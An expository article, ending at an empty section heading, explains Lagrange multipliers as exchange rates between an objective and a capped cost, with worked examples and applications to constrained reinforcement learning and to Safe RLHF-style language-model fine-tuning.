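# Lagrange multipliers as implicit exchange rates between an objective and its constraints

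## Constraints, thresholds and multipliers

When somebody maximises one quantity while limiting another, the Lagrange multiplier measures how much more of the first quantity a slightly looser limit would yield. Economists have long interpreted multipliers as prices. AI researchers use them to train systems to do well at a task while keeping some measured harm below a threshold. In both uses, the multiplier is an exchange rate between the two quantities, and whoever sets the limit also sets the rate, often without knowing its value.

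### Weights and caps

Suppose a designer wants to maximise an objective, R, while keeping a second quantity, the constraint cost C, small. There are two common ways to do this. The designer can fix a weight w in advance and maximise R − wC, or choose a threshold τ, also called a limit or budget, and maximise R over all behaviour for which C ≤ τ.

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement of a set of simulated test environments, illustrates the difference between a fixed weight and a cap with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. With a fixed weight, the designer sets the fine before training. If trips pay well enough, reckless driving stays profitable despite the fines. With a cap, the designer sets an acceptable collision rate, and training adjusts the fine until the car meets it. OpenAI recommended the cap because "we don't have to pick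 trade-offs—instead, we pick outcomes". The designer indeed doesn't have to specify the trade-off, but there is still a fine at the end of training, and its size follows from the collision rate the designer chose.

The case for caps rests partly on convenience. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the technical paper behind Safety Gym, point out that nobody can work out the correct weight from the desired level of safety before training. Too small a weight produces unsafe behaviour, and too large a one may produce an agent that learns nothing. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning*, give the example of training a neural network with at least half of its parameters set to zero. Searching for a weight that achieved this took seven full training runs, while a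 method that worked from the threshold needed one.

Ramirez and his co-authors also argue that thresholds improve accountability, because anyone can check whether the finished system meets one, and raising it visibly relaxes the requirement. Lowering a weight relaxes the requirement just as much but looks like routine tuning. They think a weight may still describe the problem better when the second quantity is a soft preference or one goal among several. Ray and colleagues justify the cap by arguing that safety requirements generally have a saturation point, beyond which reducing C further does not make the system safer in any useful sense. That is plausible for the load on a robot's joint, which either breaks or holds, but harder to accept for collisions, since nine are better than ten regardless of the limit.

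Someone who sets a weight chooses the exchange rate between the objective and the constrained quantity, but learns the resulting quantity only after optimising. If they cap the quantity instead, the optimisation determines the exchange rate as the cap's Lagrange multiplier, which few people look at.

### The two-task example

A small example makes the price visible. Its numbers are fictitious and describe no real system. An agent works on two tasks, A and B, and on both it can earn more points by working less carefully, at the expense of more incidents. If it accepts x incidents per thousand runs on task A, it earns 12x − x² points there. If it accepts y incidents per thousand runs on task B, it earns 20y − y² points. So

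R = (12x − x²) + (20y − y²) and C = x + y.

Without a limit, the agent treats the tasks separately. Points on A peak at 36 when x = 6, and points on B peak at 100 when y = 10. The total is 136 points, with 16 incidents per thousand runs.

Now suppose the operator allows only 8 incidents, so that x + y ≤ 8. An even split, x = 4 and y = 4, earns 96 points, but the agent can do better. The marginal gain, meaning the points per incident from a very small increase in x or y, is 12 − 2x on task A and 20 − 2y on task B. At the even split these gains are 4 and 12, so moving some of the allowance from A to B raises the total. The total continues to rise until the marginal gains are equal, at x = 2 and y = 6, where both are 8. The agent then earns 20 points on A and 84 on B, for a total of 104.

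That common marginal gain of 8 points per incident is the multiplier, λ. The general method reaches it through the Lagrangian, an expression that combines the objective and the constraint:

L = R − λ(C − τ), with λ ≥ 0.

For any fixed λ, the Lagrangian subtracts λ from the objective for each unit of C above the threshold and adds λ for each unit below it. With λ = 8 and τ = 8, L is largest at x = 2 and y = 6, which is also the best choice under the cap. The term λτ does not depend on x or y, so a designer who subtracted 8 points per incident would have obtained the same behaviour. The right fixed weight therefore equals the multiplier in this example. This equality depends on the smooth, steadily diminishing returns of the two tasks, and it fails in some problems without them.

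Slack is the unused allowance, τ − C. At τ = 8 the slack is 0 and the constraint limits the objective, so the constraint is called active. At τ = 20 the agent would still stop at 16 incidents, because further carelessness loses points. The slack would be 4 and the multiplier 0. In general, λ(τ − C) = 0 at the optimum, so either the agent uses the whole allowance or an extra unit of it is worth nothing. This rule is called complementary slackness.

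Repeating the calculation for other thresholds gives the best achievable value, V(τ), the highest objective attainable under threshold τ. The payoffs are easier to handle in the form 36 − (6 − x)² and 100 − (10 − y)². Equal marginal gains of λ mean that x falls short of 6 by λ/2 and y falls short of 10 by λ/2. The total number of incidents is therefore 16 − λ, which has to equal τ, and the total loss of points is λ²/2. Hence

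V(τ) = 136 − (16 − τ)²/2, for τ from 4 to 16.

At τ = 8 the formula gives 136 − 32 = 104, as before. Below τ = 4 the formula no longer applies, because the whole allowance goes to task B and x cannot fall further. Above τ = 16 the value stays at 136. The graph of V(τ) is the trade-off curve, or Pareto frontier. Where the curve rises, increasing the objective requires accepting a higher cost.

The exchange rate is the gain in the objective per unit increase in the threshold, for a very small increase. Raising τ from 8 to 8.1 raises V from 104 to 104.795, a gain of 7.95 points per incident, which is close to the multiplier of 8. The next section proves that this rate equals the multiplier exactly in the limit, as the increase in τ approaches zero.

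The dual function helps find λ when it is not already known. For each multiplier, it gives the largest value that the Lagrangian can take. In the two-task example with τ = 8, it equals 106 at λ = 6, 104 at λ = 8 and 106 at λ = 10. It never falls below the constrained optimum, because every choice within the cap has C − τ ≤ 0 and so makes L at least as large as R. The right multiplier minimizes the dual function. The duality gap is the difference between that minimum and the constrained optimum. In this example both are 104, so the gap is zero.

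### From mechanics to shadow prices

Joseph-Louis Lagrange developed the method in the eighteenth century. His best-known use of it was in mechanics, for problems in which a constraint must hold exactly, as when a bead has to stay on a wire. Handling "at most" limits, which can leave slack, required extending the method. Harold Kuhn and Albert Tucker published the optimality conditions for such problems in 1951. William Karush had already derived them in his 1939 master's thesis, and they are now called the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions.

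The interpretation of multipliers as prices came from production planning. The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich attached a number to each scarce resource in a production plan. Koopmans, a Dutch-American economist who developed similar ideas in the West, records that Kantorovich called these numbers "resolving multipliers" in 1939 and "objectively determined valuations" in his 1959 book. Western economists called them shadow prices. Kantorovich and Koopmans shared the 1975 Nobel Memorial Prize in economics, and the *Press release* (1975) describes their work as largely independent.

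According to the *Award ceremony speech*, both concluded that shadow prices make it possible to decentralise production decisions. In the two-task example, suppose separate managers run tasks A and B, and neither knows the other's payoffs. A planner charges each of them 8 points per incident. The manager of A maximises 12x − x² − 8x and chooses 2 incidents, while the manager of B maximises 20y − y² − 8y and chooses 6. Together they use exactly the allowance of 8, without anyone having to divide it between them. The difficult part is that the planner has to know the price is 8.

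### Constrained reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives numerical rewards and shifts towards behaviour that earns more of them. The usual model is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each step. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Its expected return is the average total reward it earns, usually with a discount on later rewards. A constrained Markov decision process adds a second number to each step, a cost, and a limit on the expected total cost. The standard reference is a 1999 book by Altman, and Routledge's description of it gives delays, losses and throughput as examples. Here, R is the expected return, C is the expected total cost and τ is the cost limit. *A Unified Bellman Operator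 for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses this formulation, stating the problem as a search for the policy that maximises the Lagrangian and the multiplier that minimises that maximum.

In Safety Gym, a simulated robot crosses a cluttered space to reach a goal, press a button or push a box. By default, each kind of hazard registers a cost of 1 at every step in which the robot does the unsafe thing, such as entering a danger zone or touching a fragile vase, and 0 otherwise. Ray and colleagues cap the average number of unsafe steps per episode. Because the cap applies to an average, a policy with no unsafe steps in half of its episodes and 50 in each of the others satisfies a limit of 25. Stricter constraints cap the probability of a bad episode or the average of the worst outcomes.

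Ray and colleagues set no threshold for the environments, leaving that choice to the human designer. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) remark in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that practitioners often set the threshold arbitrarily, without considering how restrictive it is for the task. If so, the exchange rates that follow from those thresholds are arbitrary too.

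### Language models with a reward model and a cost model

Many developers fine-tune language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of responses, a second model (the reward model) learns from those comparisons to score responses, and training pushes the language model towards high scores. Training on the score alone can make the language worse or exploit errors in the reward model. Developers therefore subtract a penalty from the score, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the trained model's probabilities for responses have moved from those of a reference model. The weight on this penalty is the KL coefficient, β.

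*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) trains a model to be helpful while limiting how harmful its responses can be. These goals often conflict, since a refusal can be perfectly safe but useless. Crowdworkers judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately. The helpfulness judgements were used to train a reward model, and the harmlessness judgements to train a cost model, which tends to score harmful responses above zero and harmless ones below. The first formulation required every response to have a cost score of zero or less. Reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee that, so the final version limits the average score instead, with an adjustable constant that sets how strict the limit is.

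Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, write the whole problem in one line:

maximise E[r] − β · KL, subject to E[c] ≤ τ,

where r is the reward model's score, c is the cost model's score and E denotes an average over prompts and responses. The line contains both methods of handling a second concern, a fixed weight β on drift and a cap τ on harm. Everything before "subject to" belongs to the objective R, so the multiplier on harm counts reward net of the drift penalty.

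For a given λ, the best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by the exponential of (r − λc)/β, then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Reward and cost therefore affect a response's probability only through the net score r − λc. Suppose one response has reward 5 and cost 1, and another has reward 3 and cost −1. At λ = 0.5, the first scores 4.5 and the second 3.5. At λ = 2, the first scores 3 and the second 5. The scores are equal at λ = 1, where the first response's two extra points of reward offset its two extra points of cost. Chittepu and colleagues call the optimal λ "a shadow price for harmfulness".

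## Why the multiplier is a marginal exchange rate

In the two-task example, the multiplier of 8 nearly matched the 7.95 points per incident that the agent gained from a slightly looser limit. The two numbers are close because an agent at its optimum has already made every small change that would raise the objective without using more of the constraint's allowance. A little extra allowance then raises the objective by the same amount wherever the agent uses it.

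### The optimality conditions

The gradient of R, written ∇R, lists how fast R rises with each of the agent's choices, and ∇C does the same for C. In the two-task example,

∇R = (12 − 2x, 20 − 2y) and ∇C = (1, 1).

At the even split, x = 4 and y = 4, ∇R is (4, 12), which points in a different direction from ∇C. At the best choice under the cap, x = 2 and y = 6, it is (8, 8), or 8 times ∇C.

The gradients line up in this way with any number of choices. Suppose the constraint is active. If ∇R and ∇C pointed in different directions, some small change would raise R while keeping C the same or slightly lower, and the agent would make it. At an optimum, therefore,

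∇R = λ∇C.

λ cannot be negative, because otherwise the agent could raise R and lower C at the same time. If there is slack, the cap doesn't rule out any small change, so ∇R and λ must both be zero. This gives complementary slackness. The slack and the multiplier can also both be zero, as at τ = 16, where the agent uses its whole allowance and has no use for more.

The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions for this problem are aligned gradients, a non-negative multiplier, complementary slackness and the cap itself. They require R and C to be differentiable and the constraint to satisfy a constraint qualification, which rules out caps with no usable gradient at the optimum.

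A contrived problem shows why the qualification matters. Let R = x, C = x², and τ = 0. The only permitted choice is x = 0, where ∇R is 1 and ∇C is 0, so no λ makes the gradients match. Under a threshold τ, the best choice is x = √τ, so the trade-off curve is infinitely steep at τ = 0 and no finite exchange rate exists there.

A common qualification, Slater's condition, applies to convex problems. In a maximisation problem, convexity means that a weighted average of two choices has an objective value at least as high as the same average of their objective values, and a value of C no higher than the same average of their C values. Slater's condition then requires only that some choice have C strictly below τ. The two-task example meets it because an agent that accepts no incidents is 8 below the cap. Boyd and Vandenberghe show in *Convex Optimization* that, for convex problems satisfying Slater's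 condition, a choice is optimal if and only if it satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions with some multiplier. Without convexity, a choice can satisfy all these conditions and still be much worse than a distant alternative, because its multiplier describes only nearby trade-offs.

### The envelope theorem

The step from aligned gradients to an exchange rate is short. Suppose the operator raises the threshold by a small amount dτ and the agent's best choice moves by dz, where z stands for all its choices together. The objective changes by ∇R·dz, meaning each entry of the gradient times the change in the corresponding choice, added up. Since ∇R = λ∇C, this equals λ∇C·dz. But ∇C·dz is the change in C, and as long as the constraint stays active, C rises by exactly dτ. So V rises by λ dτ, or

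dV/dτ = λ.

Differentiating the two-task formula V(τ) = 136 − (16 − τ)²/2 gives 16 − τ, which is the multiplier at every threshold from 4 to 16. The multiplier only approximates the gain from a whole extra incident. Moving τ from 8 to 9 raises V from 104 to 111.5, a gain of 7.5 points, which lies between the multipliers of 8 at the old threshold and 7 at the new one.

The derivation does not need to specify how the agent uses the extra allowance because, when the allowance is small, the choice barely affects the gain. Suppose the agent at x = 2 and y = 6 receives an extra d incidents. If it uses them all on task A, it gains 8d − d² points, and it gains the same if it uses them all on task B. The best response is to divide them equally, which gains 8d − d²/2, or d²/2 more. That difference is half a point out of 7.5 for a whole incident and 0.005 out of 0.795 for a tenth of an incident. As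 d shrinks, the difference becomes negligible next to the 8d that any division gives.

This is an instance of the envelope theorem. When a parameter of an optimisation problem changes slightly, the best value changes at the same rate as it would if the decision-maker did not adjust, because the adjustment has no first-order effect. Here, the Lagrangian R − λ(C − τ) equals V(τ) at the optimum, and it rises at the rate λ as τ increases and everything else is held fixed. Adjusting the choices has no first-order effect because they already maximise the Lagrangian, and adjusting λ has none because it multiplies C − τ, which is zero.

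The multiplier is an exchange rate only if the agent has optimised. At the even split, an extra incident is worth about 4 points on task A and about 12 on task B, so there is no single rate. Sinander (2022), in *The Converse Envelope Theorem*, proves that the envelope formula is equivalent to a first-order condition, the general form of the requirement that no small change in the choice helps. If two ways of using a small extra allowance bring noticeably different gains per unit, the agent is not at an interior optimum and its multiplier is not yet an exchange rate.

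Milgrom (1999), in *The Envelope Theorems*, counts at least three versions of the theorem that economists use. The one that applies to the two-task example covers smooth, concave maximisation problems where the parameter enters both the objective and the constraint. The derivation above also assumed that the best choice moves smoothly as the threshold rises, but an agent might switch abruptly from one strategy to another. Milgrom and Segal (2002), in *Envelope Theorems for Arbitrary Choice Sets*, drop that assumption and show that the envelope formula holds for any choice set, wherever the best value is differentiable in the parameter.

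Their reasoning is easiest to follow when the parameter affects only the objective. If we fix the choice that is best at one parameter value and then vary the parameter, the objective under that choice never exceeds the best attainable value, and the two are equal at the starting point. The two curves therefore touch without crossing, so they have the same slope there if both have a slope. This holds even if the best choice jumps as the parameter changes. A cap is harder because changing τ changes which choices are allowed, but the next subsection shows that a version of the touching argument still works.

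The remaining condition is that V has a slope at τ. If V has a kink there instead, several multipliers satisfy the optimality conditions, and loosening the cap changes V at a different rate from tightening it. In *A nonsmooth approach to envelope theorems*, Morand, Reffett and Tarafdar use the strict Mangasarian–Fromovitz constraint qualification, which guarantees a unique multiplier at the optimum. They give sufficient conditions for V to have one-sided slopes, and stronger conditions for its slope to vary continuously, in problems that need not be convex or smooth.

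### A bound for larger changes

An operator rarely considers moving a threshold by an infinitesimal amount. For larger moves the multiplier no longer gives the exact change, but it does give a limit on it. If the duality gap at the current threshold τ is zero, then for any other threshold τ′,

V(τ′) ≤ V(τ) + λ(τ′ − τ).

To prove this, take any choice that the new threshold allows. Its cost C is at most τ′, so λ(C − τ′) is zero or negative, and subtracting it cannot lower the objective:

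R ≤ R − λ(C − τ′) = [R − λ(C − τ)] + λ(τ′ − τ).

The expression in square brackets is the Lagrangian at the old threshold. With no duality gap, its maximum over all choices is V(τ). The best choice allowed under τ′ therefore gives an objective value of at most V(τ) + λ(τ′ − τ).

On a graph, the right-hand side is a straight line that touches the trade-off curve at τ and never passes below it. In the two-task example, the line that touches the curve at τ = 8 has a slope of 8, and the curve lies below it on both sides.

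| New threshold | Change in points along the line | Actual change in points |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −32 | −40 |
| 6 | −16 | −18 |
| 9 | +8 | +7.5 |
| 12 | +32 | +24 |
| 16 | +64 | +32 |

The multiplier overstates the gain from loosening the cap and understates the loss from tightening it. The error is small for small changes, but an operator who raised the cap from 8 to 16 expecting 64 extra points would get only 32.

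Boyd and Vandenberghe draw practical conclusions from this asymmetry. If a constraint has a large multiplier, tightening it is certain to worsen the objective substantially, and if it has a small multiplier, loosening it cannot improve the objective much. But a large multiplier does not guarantee a large gain from a big relaxation, because the gains may run out almost at once, and a small one does not guarantee a small loss from a big tightening. At τ = 16 the multiplier in the two-task example is zero, and removing one incident from the allowance lowers the objective by only half a point, yet removing eight lowers it by 32. Somebody who wants a stricter safety limit and finds a multiplier near zero can infer that the first step will sacrifice little, but cannot infer how much later steps will sacrifice.

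The bound is useful because it needs no new optimisation. Knowing only that V(8) = 104 and λ = 8, the operator can rule out more than 120 points at a threshold of 10. If the operator knows the multiplier at both ends of a move, they can also bound the gain from below. At τ = 9 the multiplier is 7, and applying the bound from there gives V(8) ≤ V(9) − 7. The extra incident must therefore be worth at least 7 points and, by the bound from τ = 8, at most 8, which is why the actual gain of 7.5 fell between the two rates.

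The bound also gives the touching argument for caps. Loosening the cap raises V by at most λ per unit, and tightening it lowers V by at least λ per unit, however small the change. If V has a single slope at τ, that slope must therefore equal λ. Boyd and Vandenberghe prove the result this way, without differentiating R or C or assuming anything about how the best choice moves.

### Units and rescaling

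A multiplier's units are those of the objective divided by those of the constraint cost. In the two-task example, the multiplier of 8 means 8 points for each additional incident per thousand runs. If the operator counts incidents per million runs instead, the cap becomes 8,000 and the multiplier becomes 0.008, but the agent's behavior doesn't change. In general, multiplying R by a and both C and τ by b multiplies λ by a/b. Adding a constant to the objective, such as a fixed 50-point bonus, doesn't change λ, because only differences in R affect the rate.

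The size of a multiplier therefore means nothing without the units of both the objective and the constraint. The problem is worse when the units have no outside meaning, as with the scores of a reward model. In the previous section's language-model problem, a weight β penalises drift and a cap limits average harm. If a developer doubles every reward score and doubles β to match, the best policy stays the same but the multiplier on harm doubles, so a multiplier of 2 in one laboratory and 4 in another could describe the same trade.

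Stretching a scale unevenly also changes the multiplier, though each multiplier is correct for its own way of writing the problem. Requiring (x + y)² ≤ 64 allows exactly the same choices as requiring x + y ≤ 8, and the agent still picks x = 2 and y = 6, but the multiplier is now half a point per unit of squared incidents. Maximising the logarithm of the points also leads to the same choice, with a multiplier of 8/104, or about 0.077, which means that one more incident raises the total by about 7.7 per cent.

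Economists often avoid units by using an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity for a one per cent change in another. Here it is λτ/V = 64/104, so a one per cent larger allowance yields about 0.6 per cent more points. The elasticity is unaffected by a change of units, but it requires a meaningful zero. Adding the 50-point bonus would lower it to 64/154, or about 0.4, without changing the trade-off. Reward-model scores have no natural zero, so an elasticity is little help with them.

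### Several constraints at once

With several constraints, each has its own multiplier, and the optimality condition becomes ∇R = λ₁∇C₁ + λ₂∇C₂ + ⋯. Under the same assumptions, each multiplier is the rate at which V rises as its constraint's threshold rises and the other thresholds stay fixed.

In *CLAUSE*, Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2025) apply this to a system that answers questions by searching a knowledge graph, a network whose links between entities represent facts. The objective is accuracy, and three budgets limit the average number of edits to the part of the graph the system assembles, steps it takes, and tokens (pieces of text) it passes to the language model that writes the answer. They state that, under standard regularity conditions, the multiplier on each budget is the accuracy gained by allowing one more edit, step or token on average. They give a short proof sketch based on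 the envelope theorem but do not compare the multipliers with measured gains in accuracy.

These three multipliers can't be compared directly because their units differ in size. By default the system follows at most 4 links in a chain but may select 512 tokens, so a step is much larger relative to its budget than a token is. We would therefore expect a much smaller multiplier on tokens even if the token budget were the one limiting accuracy. A larger multiplier is also not a better one. Zhao and colleagues report a value of 0.004 for their own method and 0.001 for a rival, and treat the difference as evidence of stronger constraint learning. But by their own proposition, a high multiplier at the optimum means that loosening the budget would increase accuracy more, which depends on the budget and the task. The rival also uses a single multiplier for all its costs, so the two values may not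 have the same unit.

What can be compared is the ratio of two multipliers, provided it comes with its units. If both thresholds change slightly, V changes by

dV = λ₁ dτ₁ + λ₂ dτ₂.

For the objective to stay the same, this has to be zero, so a small increase dτ₁ allows τ₂ to fall by (λ₁/λ₂) dτ₁. The ratio λ₁/λ₂ is thus the number of units of allowance 2 that one unit of allowance 1 can replace. Suppose an extra step adds 0.02 to accuracy and an extra token adds 0.0001. One more step is then worth 200 tokens. This rate doesn't depend on the unit of the objective, since expressing accuracy as a percentage would multiply both multipliers by 100 and leave their ratio unchanged.

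If the operator in the two-task example replaces the single cap with a cap of 4 incidents on each task, the agent earns 96 points, and the multipliers are 4 on task A's cap and 12 on task B's. At the margin, one incident on B is worth three on A. Lowering A's cap by 0.03 and raising B's by 0.01 reduces total points by only about a thousandth of a point, even though the agent causes fewer incidents overall. If an incident on A does as much harm as one on B, unequal multipliers indicate waste. The single cap on the total removes this waste by letting the agent shift allowance between tasks until, at the margin, both earn 8 points per incident.

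A ratio of multipliers is useful only if both constraints are active. When the second has slack, λ₂ is zero. Reducing τ₂ within that slack leaves the objective unchanged, while any reduction in τ₁ worsens it, so there is no finite rate of exchange between them. Even when both constraints are active, the ratio holds only for small swaps, for the same reason that a single multiplier holds only for small changes.

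### Marginal, average and total cost

The multiplier is the rate at which the objective changes when a constraint shifts slightly, and it is easy to confuse with the constraint's total effect. In the two-task example, the unconstrained agent earns 136 points and the agent capped at 8 incidents earns 104, so the cap lowers the score by 32 points. The cap prevents 8 incidents, and multiplying them by the multiplier of 8 gives 64 points, twice the actual loss.

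The reason is that the early reductions were cheap. Cutting the allowance from 16 to 15 costs half a point, from 15 to 14 costs 1.5, and the cost of each further incident rises by one point until the cut from 9 to 8 costs 7.5. These eight amounts add up to 32. In calculus terms, the total cost is the area under the multiplier between the two thresholds:

V(16) − V(8) = ∫ λ(t) dt, for t from 8 to 16.

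Adding up slopes in this way requires V to be absolutely continuous, which rules out jumps, among other things. Milgrom and Segal give conditions that guarantee this. The product of 64 was too high because, by the global bound, multiplying the current λ by the number of incidents prevented always gives at least the total cost when there is no duality gap.

The multiplier also differs from two averages. The cap lowers the agent's total by 32 points and prevents 8 incidents, an average of 4 points per incident prevented. An agent allowed no incidents would earn nothing, so the 8 permitted incidents bring in 104 points, an average of 13 each. Raising or lowering the cap by one incident changes the total by about 8 points. An operator deciding whether to have a cap at all needs the 32-point total, but one deciding whether to move the cap from 8 to 7 or 9 needs the marginal rate, and either average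 would be misleading.

A single multiplier is also not enough to calculate how much an agent would gain if the limit were removed. A second agent could have the same multiplier of 8 at the same limit, but gains that fade faster, so that d extra incidents bring 8d − 8d² points. Both agents would lose about the same number of points if the limit were tightened slightly. But the second agent's points peak at 8.5 incidents, so removing the limit would gain it only 2 points, compared with 32 for the first.

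## How the exchange rate changes when the threshold moves

Moving a threshold changes the exchange rate as well as the objective. In the two-task example, the multiplier is 8 points per incident at a threshold of 8, but 12 at a threshold of 4 and only 2 at a threshold of 14. Below a threshold of 4 the agent uses its whole allowance on task B, so the multiplier equals the marginal gain there, 20 − 2τ. Over all thresholds,

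λ = 20 − 2τ for τ from 0 to 4,

λ = 16 − τ for τ from 4 to 16,

λ = 0 for τ above 16.

Loosening the cap never raises the multiplier. While task B uses the whole allowance, each extra incident allowed lowers the multiplier by 2. Once the agent splits the allowance between the tasks, each extra incident lowers it by only 1, because each task gets half of the increase and its marginal return falls half as much.

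### Concave trade-off curves

If the trade-off curve V is concave, meaning that a straight line between any two points on the curve never passes above it, then its slope never increases from left to right. The multiplier is that slope, so it never increases as the threshold rises.

The bound from the previous section gives a proof that doesn't mention slopes. Let λ be a multiplier at threshold τ and λ′ a multiplier at a looser threshold τ′. If the duality gap is zero at both, the bound applies from each end:

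V(τ′) ≤ V(τ) + λ(τ′ − τ) and V(τ) ≤ V(τ′) − λ′(τ′ − τ).

Adding the two inequalities cancels the values of V and leaves 0 ≤ (λ − λ′)(τ′ − τ). Since τ′ is larger than τ, λ′ cannot exceed λ.

In a convex problem, V is concave because the agent can average its choices. In the two-task example, the best choice at a threshold of 4 is x = 0 and y = 4, which earns 64 points. At a threshold of 12, the best choice is x = 4 and y = 8, which earns 128. The average of these choices, x = 2 and y = 6, uses 8 incidents and earns 104 points, more than 96, the average of the two scores.

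Averaging is less straightforward in reinforcement learning. Suppose one policy steers a robot to the left of an obstacle and another steers it to the right. A policy that averages their action probabilities at every step may switch between left and right and hit the obstacle. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, avoid this problem by averaging the policies' occupation measures instead. A policy's occupation measure is the share of time it spends in each combination of state and action, with later steps counting for less. Expected return and expected cost are both sums weighted by these shares. For any two policies and any mixing proportion, some policy has exactly the mixed occupation measure, so its expected return and cost are the corresponding averages of the originals. V is therefore concave, even though return is not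 a concave function of the policy. If rewards are also bounded and Slater's condition holds, the duality gap is zero.

An operator can get the same averages by tossing a coin before each run to choose which of the two policies to follow throughout that run. This works only because the cap applies to an average over runs.

The theorem covers every possible policy, but a neural network can represent only some of them. Paternain and colleagues show that the resulting loss becomes small as the network gets better at approximating arbitrary policies. But their result concerns the best policy the network could represent, which training may not find, so measured trade-off curves can still bend the wrong way.

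Even without concavity, raising a fixed weight on the constrained quantity C never increases the value of C at the optimum. Suppose one choice maximises R − w₁C and another maximises R − w₂C, with w₁ larger than w₂. Each choice scores at least as well as the other under its own weight. Adding the two inequalities gives (w₁ − w₂)(C₁ − C₂) ≤ 0, so C₁ is at most C₂. The argument works without gradients and for any set of choices. In *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources* (1963), Everett made the general point that multipliers apply to any real-valued objective over any set, and that any solution they produce is a true one, though for some problems they produce none.

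### Kinks

In the two-task example the multiplier changes gradually, but it can also jump. Suppose an operator has only three policies and can choose among them at random before each run:

| Policy | Average cost | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0 | 10 |
| Moderate | 0.4 | 17 |
| Reckless | 1 | 20 |

For a threshold between 0 and 0.4, the best plan mixes the careful and moderate policies. At τ = 0.2, the operator uses each half the time and earns 13.5. Moving from careful to moderate gains 7 units of reward for 0.4 units of cost, a rate of 17.5, which is the same for every threshold below 0.4. Between 0.4 and 1, the best plan mixes the moderate and reckless policies. Moving from moderate to reckless gains 3 units of reward for 0.6 units of cost, a rate of 5. Above τ = 1, the rate is zero.

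At τ = 0.4 itself, the operator always uses the moderate policy, and any number from 5 to 17.5 is a valid multiplier. The moderate policy wins or ties at every weight in that range. With a weight of 10, for example, its net score is 13, and the other two policies each score 10. On the graph, the two straight pieces of the trade-off curve meet in a corner, and many lines touch that corner without passing below the curve. *Faster Algorithm and Sharper Analysis for Constrained Markov Decision Process* (2021) proves that every optimal multiplier gives such a line in constrained reinforcement learning.

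The trade-off at a kink therefore has two rates. Reward rises by 5 per unit of cost if the operator loosens the cap slightly, and falls by 17.5 per unit if they tighten it slightly. These are the smallest and largest valid multipliers. An algorithm that returns a multiplier of 10 can still have solved the problem correctly, but 10 is not the exchange rate in either direction.

Corners like this are normal in linear programs, in which the objective and constraints are weighted sums of the choices. MOSEK's *Sensitivity Analysis*, a chapter in an optimisation program's manual, explains that the best value of a linear program is a piecewise linear function of any bound, and that the slope of each piece is the shadow price. A constrained Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions becomes a linear program when the operator chooses the occupation measure directly. Its multiplier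 is then a step function of the threshold, constant over a range before dropping abruptly. With many states, the steps may be too small to notice.

With a staircase, neither the threshold nor the multiplier always determines the other. Raising the cap from 0.1 to 0.3 doesn't change the exchange rate, and doubling a fixed weight from 6 to 12 doesn't change the policy.

### The KL-regularised case

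A penalty on drift from a reference model smooths these corners. In the language-model problem from earlier, the best policy for a given λ reweights the reference model's responses by the exponential of (r − λc)/β. Chittepu and colleagues substitute this policy into the Lagrangian and obtain the dual function in closed form:

g(λ) = β · Eₓ[ln E_ref exp((r − λc)/β)] + λτ.

Here E_ref averages over the reference model's responses to one prompt, and Eₓ averages over prompts. The slope of the dual function is

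g′(λ) = τ − E[c],

where E[c] is the average cost under the reweighted policy. At a minimum with λ above zero, the slope is zero and the average cost equals the threshold.

To find how λ moves with τ, we need to know how the average cost responds to λ. Consider a single prompt, and let c̄ be the policy's average cost on it. When λ rises by a small amount dλ, each response's probability changes by the factor

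1 − (c − c̄) dλ/β.

Responses that cost more than average lose probability and the others gain it. Multiplying each change in probability by the response's cost and adding up gives a change in average cost of −Var(c) dλ/β, where Var(c) is the variance of cost among the responses to that prompt. Averaging over prompts gives

dE[c]/dλ = −E[Var(c)]/β.

While the cap is active, E[c] equals τ, so

dλ/dτ = −β / E[Var(c)].

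The variance and β are both positive, so the multiplier falls as the threshold rises. It falls quickly when nearly all responses to the same prompt have similar costs, and more slowly when their costs differ widely, because a small increase in λ then moves a lot of probability from high-cost responses to low-cost ones. Differences in cost between prompts do not affect this rate, since the policy chooses its responses but not the prompts. A larger β makes the multiplier more sensitive to the threshold, because it holds the policy closer to the reference model, so a given reduction in cost requires a larger change in λ.

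The formula applies at the corner in the three-policy example once a small drift penalty is added. Suppose the reference plan uses each policy a third of the time, and the operator subtracts β times the KL divergence from that plan. At τ = 0.4, the average cost is exactly 0.4 only if the reckless policy has two-thirds of the careful policy's probability. The reckless policy's net score is 20 − λ and the careful policy's is 10, so exp((10 − λ)/β) = 2/3, which gives λ = 10 + 0.41β. With β = 1 the multiplier is 10.4, whereas without the penalty it could be anything from 5 to 17.5. The plan uses the moderate policy 91 per cent of the time and the variance of the cost is 0.021, so λ still falls steeply, at a rate of about 47 per unit of threshold. Raising the threshold by 0.01 therefore lowers the multiplier by about half a unit.

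The smoothing depends on reoptimising the policy for each multiplier. In *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) make this point about a related penalty that rewards varied behaviour. If the policy is fixed and its average cost equals the limit, the term λ(τ − C) is zero for every λ, so every multiplier gives the same value of the Lagrangian. The minimising multiplier is zero if the cost is slightly below the limit, and the largest one allowed if the cost is slightly above. The exchange rate therefore cannot be inferred from a policy that exactly meets its limit without also knowing what the policy would do under a different multiplier. Yu and colleagues train agents with a modified dual function whose curvature includes the same kind of term, the variance of cost across whole runs divided by a temperature that plays the role of β.

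### Two responses and a very strict cap

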